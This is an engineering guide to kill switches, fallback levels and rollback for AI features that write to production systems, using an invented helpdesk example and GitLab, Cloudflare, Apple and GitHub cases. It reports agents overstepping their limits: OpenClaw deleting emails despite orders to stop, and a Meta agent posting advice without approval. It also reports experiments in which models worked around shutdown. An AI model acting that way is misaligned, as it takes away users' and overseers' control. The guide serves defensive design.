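# Kill switches, rollback and partial output for AI features that write to production systems

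## How an AI feature writes to live systems, and what can go wrong

Many business products now include a feature built on a language model. Some of these features send the model's text directly to a live system outside themselves, instead of displaying it for someone to copy. For example, they may save it to a customer record, post it on a support ticket or send it as an email. This step is called write-back.

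Customer support software has many such features. According to Gorgias' *Introducing AI Summaries in the Ticket View*, the company's helpdesk product automatically creates a summary whenever a ticket closes. Leena AI's *Case Summary & Wrap Up* describes a similar feature that also suggests the root cause of the problem. The Case Management Agent in Microsoft's customer service software writes summaries, fills in case fields, emails customers and closes cases. For emails and closures, an administrator can require a person to approve each draft or let the agent act alone. When it acts alone, the agent closes a case if the customer ignores a set number of follow-up emails. Microsoft's *Resolve customer emails autonomously with AI* (2026) announced a feature for 30 September 2026 that handles incoming customer emails from start to finish without a person.

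### One write, from trigger to effect

In this invented example, a company closes 40 support tickets a minute. An AI tool posts a summary on each closed ticket and fills in the "root cause" field, and for some tickets it also emails the customer. Normally 1% of the summaries are seriously wrong, for example because they give a false cause or report a promise that nobody made. Then the model's supplier updates it, and the share rises to 15%. The number of seriously wrong summaries goes from one every two and a half minutes to six a minute.

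Good or bad, every summary takes the same path:

1. A support worker closes a ticket, and the helpdesk system notifies the tool. This is the trigger.
2. The tool reads its source data, such as the customer's messages and the staff's notes. For a comparable feature, ServiceNow's *Generate the resolution notes for an incident by using Now Assist* lists five source fields: short description, description, state, work notes and additional comments.
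3. The tool combines this data with fixed instructions that the team wrote. The result is the prompt.
4. The tool sends the prompt to the model, usually on a provider's servers, and receives text back. This is the model call.
5. Ordinary code parses the reply, splitting it into a summary, a root cause and perhaps an email.
6. More code runs checks. Is the root cause on the list of permitted values? Is the summary empty, or too long?
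7. The output joins a queue, so that the helpdesk system receives writes at a pace it can handle.
8. The write-back follows. It consists of up to three separate writes: the post, the field and the email.
9. Other systems copy the result into search indexes, reports and customers' inboxes.

A write is in flight if the tool has requested or queued it but it has not yet visibly taken effect. Stopping the model does not stop these writes. If the queue is five minutes long when someone cuts off the model calls, 200 summaries are still on their way to tickets, and about 30 of them are seriously wrong. The three writes can also fail separately. A network timeout may leave the tool unable to tell whether the email went out. Retrying may then send it twice unless the write carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system carry out a repeated write only once.

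One wrong value can spread before anything leaves the helpdesk. To set up Microsoft's agent, an administrator lists the fields it should fill and can add conditions. In Microsoft's documented example, the agent also updates the product, priority and serial number of any case in the category "product defect", so a wrong category would put three more fields at risk. Microsoft recommends switching on audit history, which logs changes to the records. ServiceNow can generate knowledge articles from the data in a case record, and Leena AI's recommendations draw on up to five earlier issues from the same user, so a false root cause could carry over into text generated later.

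A single bad write can have effects beyond the record it changes. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. His medical record contained a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI", a tool from the company Anima Health. The summary falsely listed type 2 diabetes, likely angina and a set of medications, and gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. According to a health service representative, the person checking the tool's output at the doctors' practice noticed the mistake and started a corrected version, then got distracted and saved the original. The failure therefore came at the write-back, after the check had caught the error. The saved entry apparently led to the screening invitation.

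### Why rolling back the software is not enough

When a new release of ordinary software causes problems, engineers usually put the previous version back. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, calls this kind of rollback probably the most common generic mitigation, meaning an action that limits many sorts of outage before anyone fully understands them. Rollback works when a release caused the problem. In the invented example, the support team released nothing. The model changed on the provider's servers, so putting back last week's code wouldn't help, because it would call the same updated model.

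This can happen under ordinary settings. Microsoft Azure lets customers choose an update policy for each model they deploy. Two of the three policies move the deployment to a newer version automatically, either when a new default version arrives or when the current one expires. Customers can opt out, but then the deployment stops working once Microsoft retires the model. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and it keeps the previous major version available until retirement, so a customer can switch back. Switching back rolls back only the model, which is a separate action from rolling back the code and is possible only while the old version still exists.

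Other changes come with less warning. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two publish a central list of which dated version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat" has been in service since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. A provider can also change its own system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), its safety filters or its routing of requests without changing the model name.

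In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often models served through APIs appear to change. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the first token, or word fragment, of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and none of the providers they contacted confirmed a specific change, though one, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and host, and none occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Choosing a dated version from a provider with a steady record probably removes much of the risk, but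 the provider will eventually retire that version.

If the model does change, the support tool's error alarms don't go off, because the model call succeeds and the reply parses. "Billing error" is a permitted root cause, so it is accepted whether or not billing was the cause. Vanlightly's *Remediation* notes that results can be structurally correct and pass validation while their content is badly wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5% of the serious generative AI incidents it classified, the main symptom was a call that completed without error and returned invalid output. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of all generative AI incidents, against 13.7% for other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were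 still in development or preview at the time, so monitoring may well have improved since.

In March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, work worse for some users. One introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests, and it lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Another change added a short instruction to the system prompt to limit the length of replies. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, but a broader set of evaluations, run after users had complained, showed a 3% drop. Anthropic could undo each change once it had found it, but finding the changes was slow.

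In medicine, patients may be the ones who find an AI tool's errors. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* covers a warning from Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, about tools that write up consultations. One tool replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Another left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription. A formatting check would not catch either error.

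Even a quick, successful rollback leaves the posted text in place. Suppose the support team switches back to the old model after an hour. New summaries return to normal, but the 2,400 posted during that hour, about 360 of them seriously wrong, remain in the helpdesk's database. Mace lists data rollback as a separate kind of mitigation for this reason. Restoring the whole database to its state an hour earlier would remove the bad summaries, along with everything staff had typed since. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, reproduced the problem with small text files: an agent edited a file, another writer changed it, and the experimenters then restored the saved original. The other writer's changes were lost in all eight trials.

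A more selective repair needs information that the tool stored beforehand. A provenance record identifies the run, model version, prompt version and source data that produced a given write, so the team can pick out the summaries from the bad hour. A before-image is the value a field held just before the AI feature changed it. Without one, the team may know that "billing error" is wrong but have no earlier value to restore.

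### Stopping, carrying on and repairing

The team therefore needs different tools for three jobs: stopping new harm, giving staff and customers something safe to work with in the meantime, and repairing what the AI feature has already written.

A kill switch is a permanent control outside the model that stops a feature from generating or writing. Using it doesn't require a new software release. Teams easily mistake it for a launch flag, a temporary setting they use to roll a feature out gradually and delete once the rollout is complete. *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed*, an engineer's essay on tianpan.co, describes an imagined incident in which a team deletes its launch flag and then finds it has no other fast way to turn the feature off.

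Tickets keep closing at 40 a minute after the kill switch is used. Even when the problem was at its worst, 34 of every 40 summaries had no serious errors, so turning everything off also loses those summaries. A team can prepare by choosing fallback levels in advance, which are more limited ways of running the feature, such as saving drafts without posting them. Another fallback level is partial output, where the tool leaves out anything it could not produce or support and lists what is missing.

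Repair takes longest, and every minute of delay in stopping the feature adds to it. Ten more minutes add 60 seriously wrong summaries. Mace argues for limiting the damage before investigating the cause, because users continue to suffer while engineers investigate. Vanlightly warns that an agent that has lost track of a system's real state may do more damage when told to fix it. He suggests that recovery may have to rely on people and on controls outside the agent.

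### Which effects can be undone

How much repair can achieve depends on the kind of effect. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information in the model's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made to the outside world, which are only partly recoverable. It calls an action *a* reversible if an inverse action *a*⁻¹ exists such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, meaning that carrying out the action and then its inverse leaves the world as it was.

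Waghmare and Sufi turn this into three practical conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write that state back. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The root cause field can meet all three. If the tool replaced "delivery delay" with "billing error" and kept the before-image, the team can restore the old value, provided nobody has relied on the new one.

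An effect is compensatable if it cannot be erased but a further step can reach an acceptable result with known and limited losses. If the false root cause led the billing system to charge a customer, a refund would return the money, but both entries would stay on the statement. The refund is a compensating action, a new operation that offsets an earlier one.

Sending an email is irreversible once the customer has read it. The team can and usually should send a correction, which is also a compensating action, but the customer still knows what the first email said. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

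Their full scale has five levels. It also includes "no effect" at one end and "hard to recover", just short of irreversible, for cases that need a person or an outside process. They drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible, 39 hard to recover, 18 compensatable and only 31 fully restorable. These labels are shaky judgements. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, his 148 ratings matched the draft labels in 75 cases and were more severe in 67. Research on agents has given recovery little attention so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

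A write can also become harder to undo over time, because people act on what they read. The Information reported that, in March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted an answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice. For nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, employees without authorisation could access sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had misused user data. A forum post is easy to delete, but deleting this one after the employee had followed its advice would not have closed the access.

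## The switch that stops generation or writing

In the invented support tool, a summary passes through several programs before it reaches a ticket. A team can put a kill switch at any of them, and the switch's position determines what keeps running after someone uses it.

### Where a switch can sit

The most visible place for the switch is the user interface. Hiding a "Summarise" button stops people from starting new summaries, but it wouldn't stop the support tool, where closing a ticket triggers the summary. Hiding the panel that displays the summaries could do harm, because the tool would keep posting them and staff would no longer notice the errors.

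An application flag is a stored setting that the tool's code reads before it builds a prompt. Turning it off stops new summaries, but not those already in the queue or those produced by code that never reads the flag, such as a nightly job that retries failed summaries.

Some companies send their model calls through a model gateway, a shared program between their applications and the model providers. A switch there covers every feature that uses the gateway, including ones the engineer on duty doesn't know about. It can also redirect calls to another model. It doesn't affect text the model has already returned or features that call the provider directly.

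The queue worker is the program that runs jobs from the queue. A switch in the worker stops summaries that the model has finished but the tool has not yet posted. It can't recall a write already sent to the helpdesk, even if the helpdesk hasn't confirmed it.

Finally, an administrator can revoke the write credential, the key the tool uses to log in to the helpdesk. The helpdesk then refuses the tool's writes, whatever the tool's own code does. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that this works because a model asked to send an email only produces a request, which a conventional program that holds the account has to carry out. Revoking that program's credential or cutting its connection stops the program regardless of what the model produces.

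Revoking the helpdesk key, though, also stops any other tool that shares it. It doesn't stop customer emails if they go out through another service with a separate key. The team may also lose the access it needs to correct the bad posts, so it should keep a different credential for repairs.

### Why a typed instruction is not a switch

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her Mac mini. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It began clearing the inbox anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, but it carried on. In Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she says she couldn't stop it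 from her phone and had to run to the computer, where she killed the processes. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue blamed the size of her real inbox. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. This time the agent ran out of room in its context and compacted it, replacing earlier text with a shorter version that left out her instruction to wait for approval. That explains the deletions, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent ignored the later orders to stop, which it had only just received.

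Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded "stop" message. Such a command can be a real switch because ordinary code recognises it and ends the run. Any other wording reaches the model as more text, and Perez describes an instruction as only another consideration that the model weighs. He also reviews experiments in which models worked around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The scenarios were stylised, and he says they show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common. A support tool is more likely to lose or misread an instruction to stop than to work around it.

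An agent can also obey instructions it should refuse. In another case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A switch outside the model can require a login instead of relying on the agent to recognize its owner.

### Separate switches for generating and writing

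A team needs separate switches for generation and write-back, because different faults call for different combinations. If the model provider has an outage, the tool should stop calling the model but can still write the 200 queued summaries, which it generated before the outage. If the helpdesk is overloaded, the tool should pause its writes but may keep generating. If the summaries are wrong, both should stop, at least until someone understands the fault. Engineers can then turn generation back on with writes still off, and examine new output without putting any of it on a ticket.

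The queue worker has to check the write switch immediately before each write, even if the tool checked it before queuing the job. If the tool checks only when a ticket closes, the worker might post the summary five minutes later, after someone has disabled writes.

GitLab, which makes a software development platform, runs its background jobs this way, whether or not they involve AI. GitLab's *Disabling Sidekiq workers* describes a switch for each type of job. Sidekiq, the program that runs the jobs, checks the switch before running each one, so the switch also applies to jobs that were already waiting. If the switch is off, Sidekiq postpones the job for five minutes and checks again, repeating this until the switch is back on. A second switch deletes the jobs instead of postponing them, and it overrides the first.

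Each process caches the setting for one minute to save lookups, so a stop can take about a minute to reach every process. In that time, the support tool would post 40 more summaries. At only 40 writes a minute, the tool can easily read the current setting before each write.

GitLab added the delete switch after an incident in June 2023. Engineers had paused one type of job because it was overloading a database, and the repair took a couple of days. By then, more than two million jobs were waiting, according to GitLab's *Blackhole for Sidekiq jobs*. Releasing them all at once would have caused another overload. The engineers knew the jobs no longer had any value, so they moved them to a queue that no worker was watching and deleted that queue, which took several configuration changes. GitLab now recommends releasing a backlog in steps, starting with 10% of the jobs. An alert also fires if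 jobs have been on hold for three hours, in case someone has forgotten the switch.

Postponing AI writes is riskier than postponing most background jobs. A job that recalculates a total will give the right answer once engineers have fixed the code, but a queued write already contains the model's text, so it will post the same false root cause whenever it runs. After a quality failure, the team should move the queued writes out of the worker's queue, then discard or regenerate them.

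### How many wrong posts a delay causes

The number of wrong posts depends on how quickly the stop takes effect and on what happens to the queue:

wrong posts = error rate × (posts per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect + queued posts still released)

In the invented example, with its 15% error rate and 40 posts a minute, the clock starts when the first summary from the updated model reaches a ticket. Say staff need 20 minutes to notice the problem and five to decide what to do, and the switch needs one more to reach every process. That makes 26 minutes. If the switch stops only generation, the 200 queued summaries still go out:

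0.15 × (40 × 26 + 200) = 186

If the queue worker drops the queued summaries, the number of seriously wrong posts is 0.15 × (40 × 26) = 156, which is 30 fewer than if it posts them. Dropping the queue also discards 170 summaries without serious errors, but the tool can produce those again later.

Of the 186 wrong posts, 120 come from the 20 minutes before anyone notices. Making the switch instantaneous would prevent only six, but the team still needs a switch that works without a software release. tianpan.co's *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* puts a standard software rollback at 20 to 40 minutes from alert to recovery, an engineer's rule of thumb rather than a measurement. If the team had to turn the feature off that way, the total would be between 270 and 390.

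The sum gives every post the same weight, but one email that promises a customer a refund may cause more trouble than a dozen posts that give the wrong root cause. That is a reason to give emails their own switch.

### How much one switch should turn off

An engineer will hesitate to use a switch that turns off everything for everyone. A narrower switch can cover a single feature, customer, model version or type of action. If one customer's source data is corrupt, the engineer can turn off summaries for that customer alone. If the tool is sending bad emails, the engineer can turn off email and let the tool continue to post summaries.

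Developers have to build in the ability to turn a feature off for a single project before they need it. GitLab's *Use ChatOps to enable and disable feature flags* explains how to turn a flag on for one user, group or project. But once a flag is on for everybody, turning it off for a single project requires a second, override flag. Developers have to write the code so that the feature runs only when the main flag is on and the override is off for that project.

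Filtering queued writes by model version needs preparation too, because each write must include the version that produced it. If the provider changed the model without renaming it, the team would have to filter by when the tool generated each summary instead.

Commercial agents often have less precise controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let customers stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. The researchers didn't test the products, so some may have controls that their makers never described.

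### Keeping the switch available

GitLab gives each flag a type so that a clean-up of launch flags doesn't also remove kill switches. Most of its flags are meant to make releases less risky and may stay in the code for at most two months. A program can delete them once they expire. Flags of the "ops" type control how the product runs and have no time limit, but someone must confirm every 12 months that GitLab still needs them. Each ops flag also needs a runbook, which gives written instructions on when to use the flag.

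The name of a switch can matter if somebody deletes it by mistake. In GitLab's production systems, checking a flag that has no definition returns "false". Suppose the support tool stops writing only when "summary writes disabled" is true. If that flag is deleted, the tool keeps writing and the team has lost its switch without knowing it. If the tool instead writes only when "summary writes allowed" is true, the same mistake stops the writes, and someone will soon report the problem.

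**Who may use it.** tianpan.co warns that an engineer who isn't sure of having permission will wait for someone senior to wake up. It suggests authorising the engineer on duty in advance, either for every setting or only for the milder ones, with a director's approval needed to turn the feature off completely. Under the second arrangement, each minute spent looking for the director would add six wrong posts in the support tool. Support staff are also likely to see the errors before any engineer does. Perez describes a rule for Californian oil refineries under which any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. A helpdesk could similarly let any member of staff request a stop with one click.

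Ordinary safeguards on flag changes can block or delay a kill switch. GitLab restricts changes to people with access to a chat bot, and it logs who changed which flag and when. It also blocks people from rolling out features by flag during severe incidents, which is sensible for a launch, but a kill switch is most useful during those incidents. The check that enforces the block can take up to 300 seconds, enough time for another 30 wrong posts in the support tool. For this reason, GitLab's instructions for pausing background jobs include an option to skip the check.

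The chat bot depends on GitLab's own API, which may be down during an incident. GitLab's *Feature Flags* describes another way to turn off a flag in such cases. Someone with direct access to a particular server checks the flag's name, turns the flag off from a console, tells colleagues in the production channel and records the change afterwards.

The tool also needs a rule for when it can't read the switch. It can "fail open" and carry on as if the feature were on, or "fail closed" and stop. GitLab recommends that outside programs that read its flags, such as code editor extensions, fail open once a launch is complete. Otherwise, removing an old launch flag would break the feature for anyone who hadn't updated their extension.

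The case for failing closed is stronger for a write switch. According to Perez, chemical plants commonly work this way, with a loss of power or signal driving the process towards a safe state. If the queue worker can't reach the flag service, it could use the last setting it read, then after a minute or two hold its writes without deleting them. Emails could stop immediately. However, any fault in the flag service would then delay summaries, which a team might not accept for a feature whose writes are easy to undo.

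### Fallback levels

Choosing fallback levels in advance spares the engineer on duty from having to invent a substitute at two in the morning. tianpan.co proposes five positions for the switch: normal operation, a more conservative model, declining to answer more often, a fixed response, and off. For features that write to live systems it makes sense to add draft only. The support tool might have these levels:

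| Level | What the tool does | Failure it suits | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Posts summaries, fills in fields and sends emails | None | Relies on the model and the checks working |
| More conservative model | Calls an older or smaller model with a steadier record | Provider outage; bad model update | The new model receives the same faulty prompt or data |
| Draft only | Shows the text to a member of staff, who decides whether to save it | More errors than usual in output that is still mostly useful | Staff may approve drafts without reading them |
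| Partial output | Posts what it can support and lists what is missing | Missing or unreadable source data | Confident errors can pass the checks |
| Fixed text or raw source | Posts "No summary available" or a link to the original messages | Widespread false statements; no working model | Staff have to read the whole ticket |
| Off | Generates and writes nothing | Leaked private data; actions nobody authorised | Staff lose every benefit of the feature |

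The right level depends on the type of fault as well as its severity. For confident false statements, tianpan.co recommends more refusals or fixed text, and for a run of server errors, a different model. In the invented example, the supplier's update caused the errors, so an older model would probably fix them if the supplier still offers it. But the engineer on duty doesn't know the cause yet, so a reasonable first step is to switch posts and fields to draft only and turn emails off, then try the older model on the drafts.

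### A real failover runbook

GitLab publishes its runbook for Code Suggestions, an AI feature that proposes code to programmers as they type. The feature doesn't write to live systems by itself, so the runbook deals only with generation. It covers what to do when a model provider has an outage, and the procedure differs sharply between the product's two halves.

For code generation, which produces larger blocks of code, an engineer types one command in the company's production chat channel: `/chatops gitlab run feature set incident_fail_over_generation_provider true`. Requests then go to a backup model from another provider. Changing `true` to `false` switches back. The command doesn't include the option that skips the production check, so the engineer may have to add it during a severe incident.

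Code completion, which finishes the line a programmer is typing, has no such switch. GitLab's gateway normally sends 75% of these requests to a copy of the model Codestral hosted by Fireworks and 25% to one hosted by Google's Vertex service. To move away from Fireworks, an engineer edits the two weights in a file, gets the change merged and deploys the gateway through an expedited process. A flag called `incident_fail_over_completion_provider` still exists, but it only changes the route that requests take, not the model. An engineer who trusted the name could set it and wrongly believe the model had changed. The runbook includes queries that show which model is handling requests, and anyone using a failover switch should run a check like this.

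The backup also has too little capacity for peak traffic. GitLab's quota on Vertex is 2.2 million input tokens per minute in each region, but peak demand in the EU is about 5.4 million, so Vertex can handle only about 40% of completions there at peak. Sending it everything would produce quota errors. If both hosts fail, the runbook suggests adding a Claude model but warns that quality and speed will differ. A team planning to fall back on another model needs to know how much of its traffic that model can handle.

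### Kill switches sold for AI agents

In 2026 several security companies began selling kill switches for agents that run inside a customer's business. Unlike the switches described so far, these usually belong to the security team and cover agents built by other departments or outside suppliers.

CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. The company says an authorised administrator can terminate a running agent, block it from restarting on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cut off its access to the corporate network. An audit trail records each action. According to the announcement, termination works first at the gateway and will "soon" work on the machines where agents run. That limits the initial version, because after an agent is stopped at the gateway, its program may still act on text and instructions it already has.

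Other vendors make similar claims. Mitchell (2026), in *Straiker launches kill switch for enterprise AI agents*, reports that Straiker says its product lets a security team take an agent offline within seconds. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* adds that Straiker's customers can withdraw an agent's access to particular tools and data. JetStream Security offers to disable one agent without disturbing the rest, and Trust3 AI can trigger its switch automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. All of these describe what the products should do, and none comes with published test results.

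CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't mention writes that an agent has already placed in another system's queue. Blocking the support tool's network access would stop a queue worker on the same network from reaching the helpdesk, but it wouldn't stop emails that a separate mail service had already accepted. A security team is also unlikely to know which of 200 queued summaries are worth keeping, so a product like this can back up the feature's own switches but can't replace them.

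Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, agreed in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that a kill switch is a useful brake, but said the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did.

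## What happened when features were switched off

Companies quite often withdraw AI features soon after launching them. In the summer of 2026, Google pulled an AI feature from Google Earth after one day, and Meta pulled an Instagram photo tool after a week (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*). Outsiders can usually see when people complained and when the company acted, but not when its staff first knew about the problem.

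### Apple's news summaries

Apple's phones can condense several notifications into one summary. In December 2024, some BBC readers received a false summary that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The feature also merged three New York Times stories into one alert with the false claim that Israel's prime minister had been arrested. CNN (2025) notes that the summaries looked almost identical to ordinary news notifications.

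The BBC complained that month. According to BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple didn't reply until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries. Critics said this wasn't enough, and the feature then got a Washington Post story wrong. On 16 January 2025 Apple gave developers a test version of its software that turned off summaries for all news and entertainment apps. It released the Mac version to the public on 27 January, the day The Eclectic Light Company published *What has changed in macOS Sequoia 15.3?* (2025). Willison (2024), a software developer, wrote about the Mangione alert on 14 December, so at least 33 days passed between the alert and the test version, and at least 44 between the alert and the public release.

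9to5Mac found that the shutdown also covered Disney+, Music, Podcasts, Shazam and YouTube, and questioned why those apps needed it. Apple overrode people's choices without erasing them, so each app's own setting stayed on, with the words "Temporarily Unavailable" underneath. In its release notes, reproduced in MacRumors' *Here Are Apple's Full Release Notes for iOS 18.3* (2025), Apple promised that people who opted in would see the summaries again once the feature returned. Neither the BBC nor CNN reported any correction sent to people who had read the false alerts.

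Apple made the change through a software update, so it took effect on each device only when the owner installed it. Owners couldn't install the change without the rest of the update. According to the Eclectic Light Company, the Mac version also fixed 57 security vulnerabilities and turned on Apple's AI features by default on supported machines.

A server-side switch is a setting that the company changes on its own computers. This is simplest when the model also runs on those computers, but Willison understood that a small model on the phone wrote these summaries. A phone could still check a setting on Apple's servers before writing each summary. A phone that can receive a news alert can usually fetch a setting too, so being offline would rarely matter.

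Such a switch could have saved most of the 11 days between the test version and the public release, plus the time people took to install it. It would have done less to shorten the 33 days before that. Building the change may have taken some of that time, but the BBC waited weeks for a reply, so slow decisions probably caused more of the delay than building and releasing the software did.

### Wikipedia's cancelled trial

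In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, stopped a summary feature before any reader saw it. It had planned a two-week trial in which about 10% of mobile visitors could choose to see simplified, AI-written summaries at the top of some articles. The trial never began, according to a 13 June correction to Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea*, although early news stories described it as already running.

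The Foundation announced the trial on 2 June and paused it a day later. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one editor who warned of "immediate and irreversible harm" to readers and to Wikipedia's reputation, and reports another's objection that the summaries would give the most prominent place on the page to a single unreliable author whom nobody else could correct. The Foundation later said it would not introduce summaries without a way for editors to moderate them.

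The Foundation had no trial text to remove, but in an earlier test it had shown AI summaries to desktop readers who had enabled a browser extension. The test ran for two weeks in December 2024. According to MediaWiki's *Simple Article Summaries*, pages with a summary received 10,198 views, and readers opened the summary 825 times. Each summary was labeled "unverified" and stayed folded until a reader clicked it. The summaries were separate from the article text, so the Foundation could withdraw them without editing any articles.

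The mobile trial would have reused the summaries from that test, so stopping the model would have changed nothing for readers. The Foundation would have needed a switch to turn off the display of the summaries.

### TikTok's narrower feature

TikTok kept its "AI overviews" feature but restricted its output. The company had been testing the feature, which described videos, with some users in the United States and the Philippines. One overview described a video of the dancer Charli D'Amelio as a collection of blueberries with toppings. Another described a ballroom performance as a person hitting their head with a rubber chicken.

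Users began posting about TikTok's AI overviews in January 2026, and complaints about absurd mistakes spread in late April. By 9 May TikTok had restricted the feature to suggesting products similar to those in a video, according to Ada Derana's *TikTok scales back AI-generated video descriptions after absurd errors* (2026), a republished BBC story. TikTok said it had found the cause but didn't disclose it. It is unclear from the story whether TikTok deleted old overviews, and users had already shared screenshots of the worst ones.

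The restriction works like a fallback level, because a poor shopping suggestion does less harm than a false statement about a named person. It may not make the model more accurate, since a model that misidentifies a dancer as blueberries could also suggest the wrong product.

### Text and settings that GitHub had already written

The case of GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, is more like that of the support tool because the AI feature left text in customers' own records. A developer found that GitHub's assistant, Copilot, had corrected a typo in a pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues review) and also added a promotion for itself and another product, Raycast. According to heise online's *Advertisement or tip?*, these "tips" appeared even in pull requests that Copilot had only edited.

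The developer published a screenshot on 30 March 2026, and GitHub disabled the tips the same day. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) found that the same text was already in more than 11,000 pull requests. GitHub blamed a programming error and promised to leave tips out of pull request comments "moving forward", but the promise did not cover tips already posted. The tips carried a fixed marker in the page's underlying text, which outsiders used to trace them to Copilot. GitHub could have used the same marker to find and delete them all.

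A few months later, GitHub did reverse settings it had already written. From 20 July 2026, turning on its Code Quality product also created a set of rules that asked Copilot to review every pull request. Customers objected that this should be their choice. On 7 August, GitHub (2026) said it had stopped creating the rules. It had also turned off the three settings involved wherever the rules still matched what it had created, leaving alone any that customers had edited. Ordinary code, not a model, had written these settings, but a team could use the same comparison to avoid overwriting a person's later correction to an AI-written field.

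### The kill switch that caused an outage

The most detailed public accounts of such controls going wrong come from internet infrastructure. Neither of the two failures described here involved an AI feature, but the same kinds of fault could disable or delay a switch on the support tool.

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks harmful requests. On 5 December 2025, its engineers used a kill switch on an internal testing tool, and errors affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

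The engineers were trying to protect those customers from a vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, that had become public that week. Cloudflare's software holds part of each request in memory to check it for attacks, and the engineers were gradually rolling out an increase in the limit from 128 KB to 1 MB. During the rollout, they noticed that the testing tool couldn't handle the new size. They turned it off because nobody needed it at the time and it had no effect on customers.

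The kill switch works on individual firewall rules. A rule selects some requests and applies an action to them, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs a second set of rules, and the testing tool depended on a rule of this type. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers had used the switch in several earlier incidents and followed the written procedure this time too. But they had never used it on an "execute" rule. The failure then took three steps:

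1. The software skipped the rule, as it should have, and the test rules didn't run.
2. Later code collected the results of all the rules. For every "execute" rule, it looked for an object that running the rule would have created.
3. Because the rule hadn't run, the object didn't exist. The code crashed, and the visitor received an error instead of the website.

The bug had been in the code for many years. It affected only customers on the older version of Cloudflare's software who also used its managed firewall rules. The newer version, written in Rust, handled the same change without error. Cloudflare says that languages with strong type systems, which check how a program uses its data, prevent this kind of mistake.

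The change went out at 08:47 through a configuration system that has no gradual rollout, and it reached the whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change through the same system at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. Of the 25 minutes from the change to recovery, 21 passed between the declaration and the reversal.

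A kill switch usually has to be fast, but this use of it wasn't urgent because the testing tool was harming nobody. If Cloudflare had first tried the change on 1% of its servers, and those servers carried typical traffic, the fault would have affected about 0.28% of traffic instead of 28%. Cloudflare already knew about the risk, because a different change had spread across its network on 18 November and caused a longer outage. The company had begun adding gradual rollouts and health checks for configuration changes but hadn't finished.

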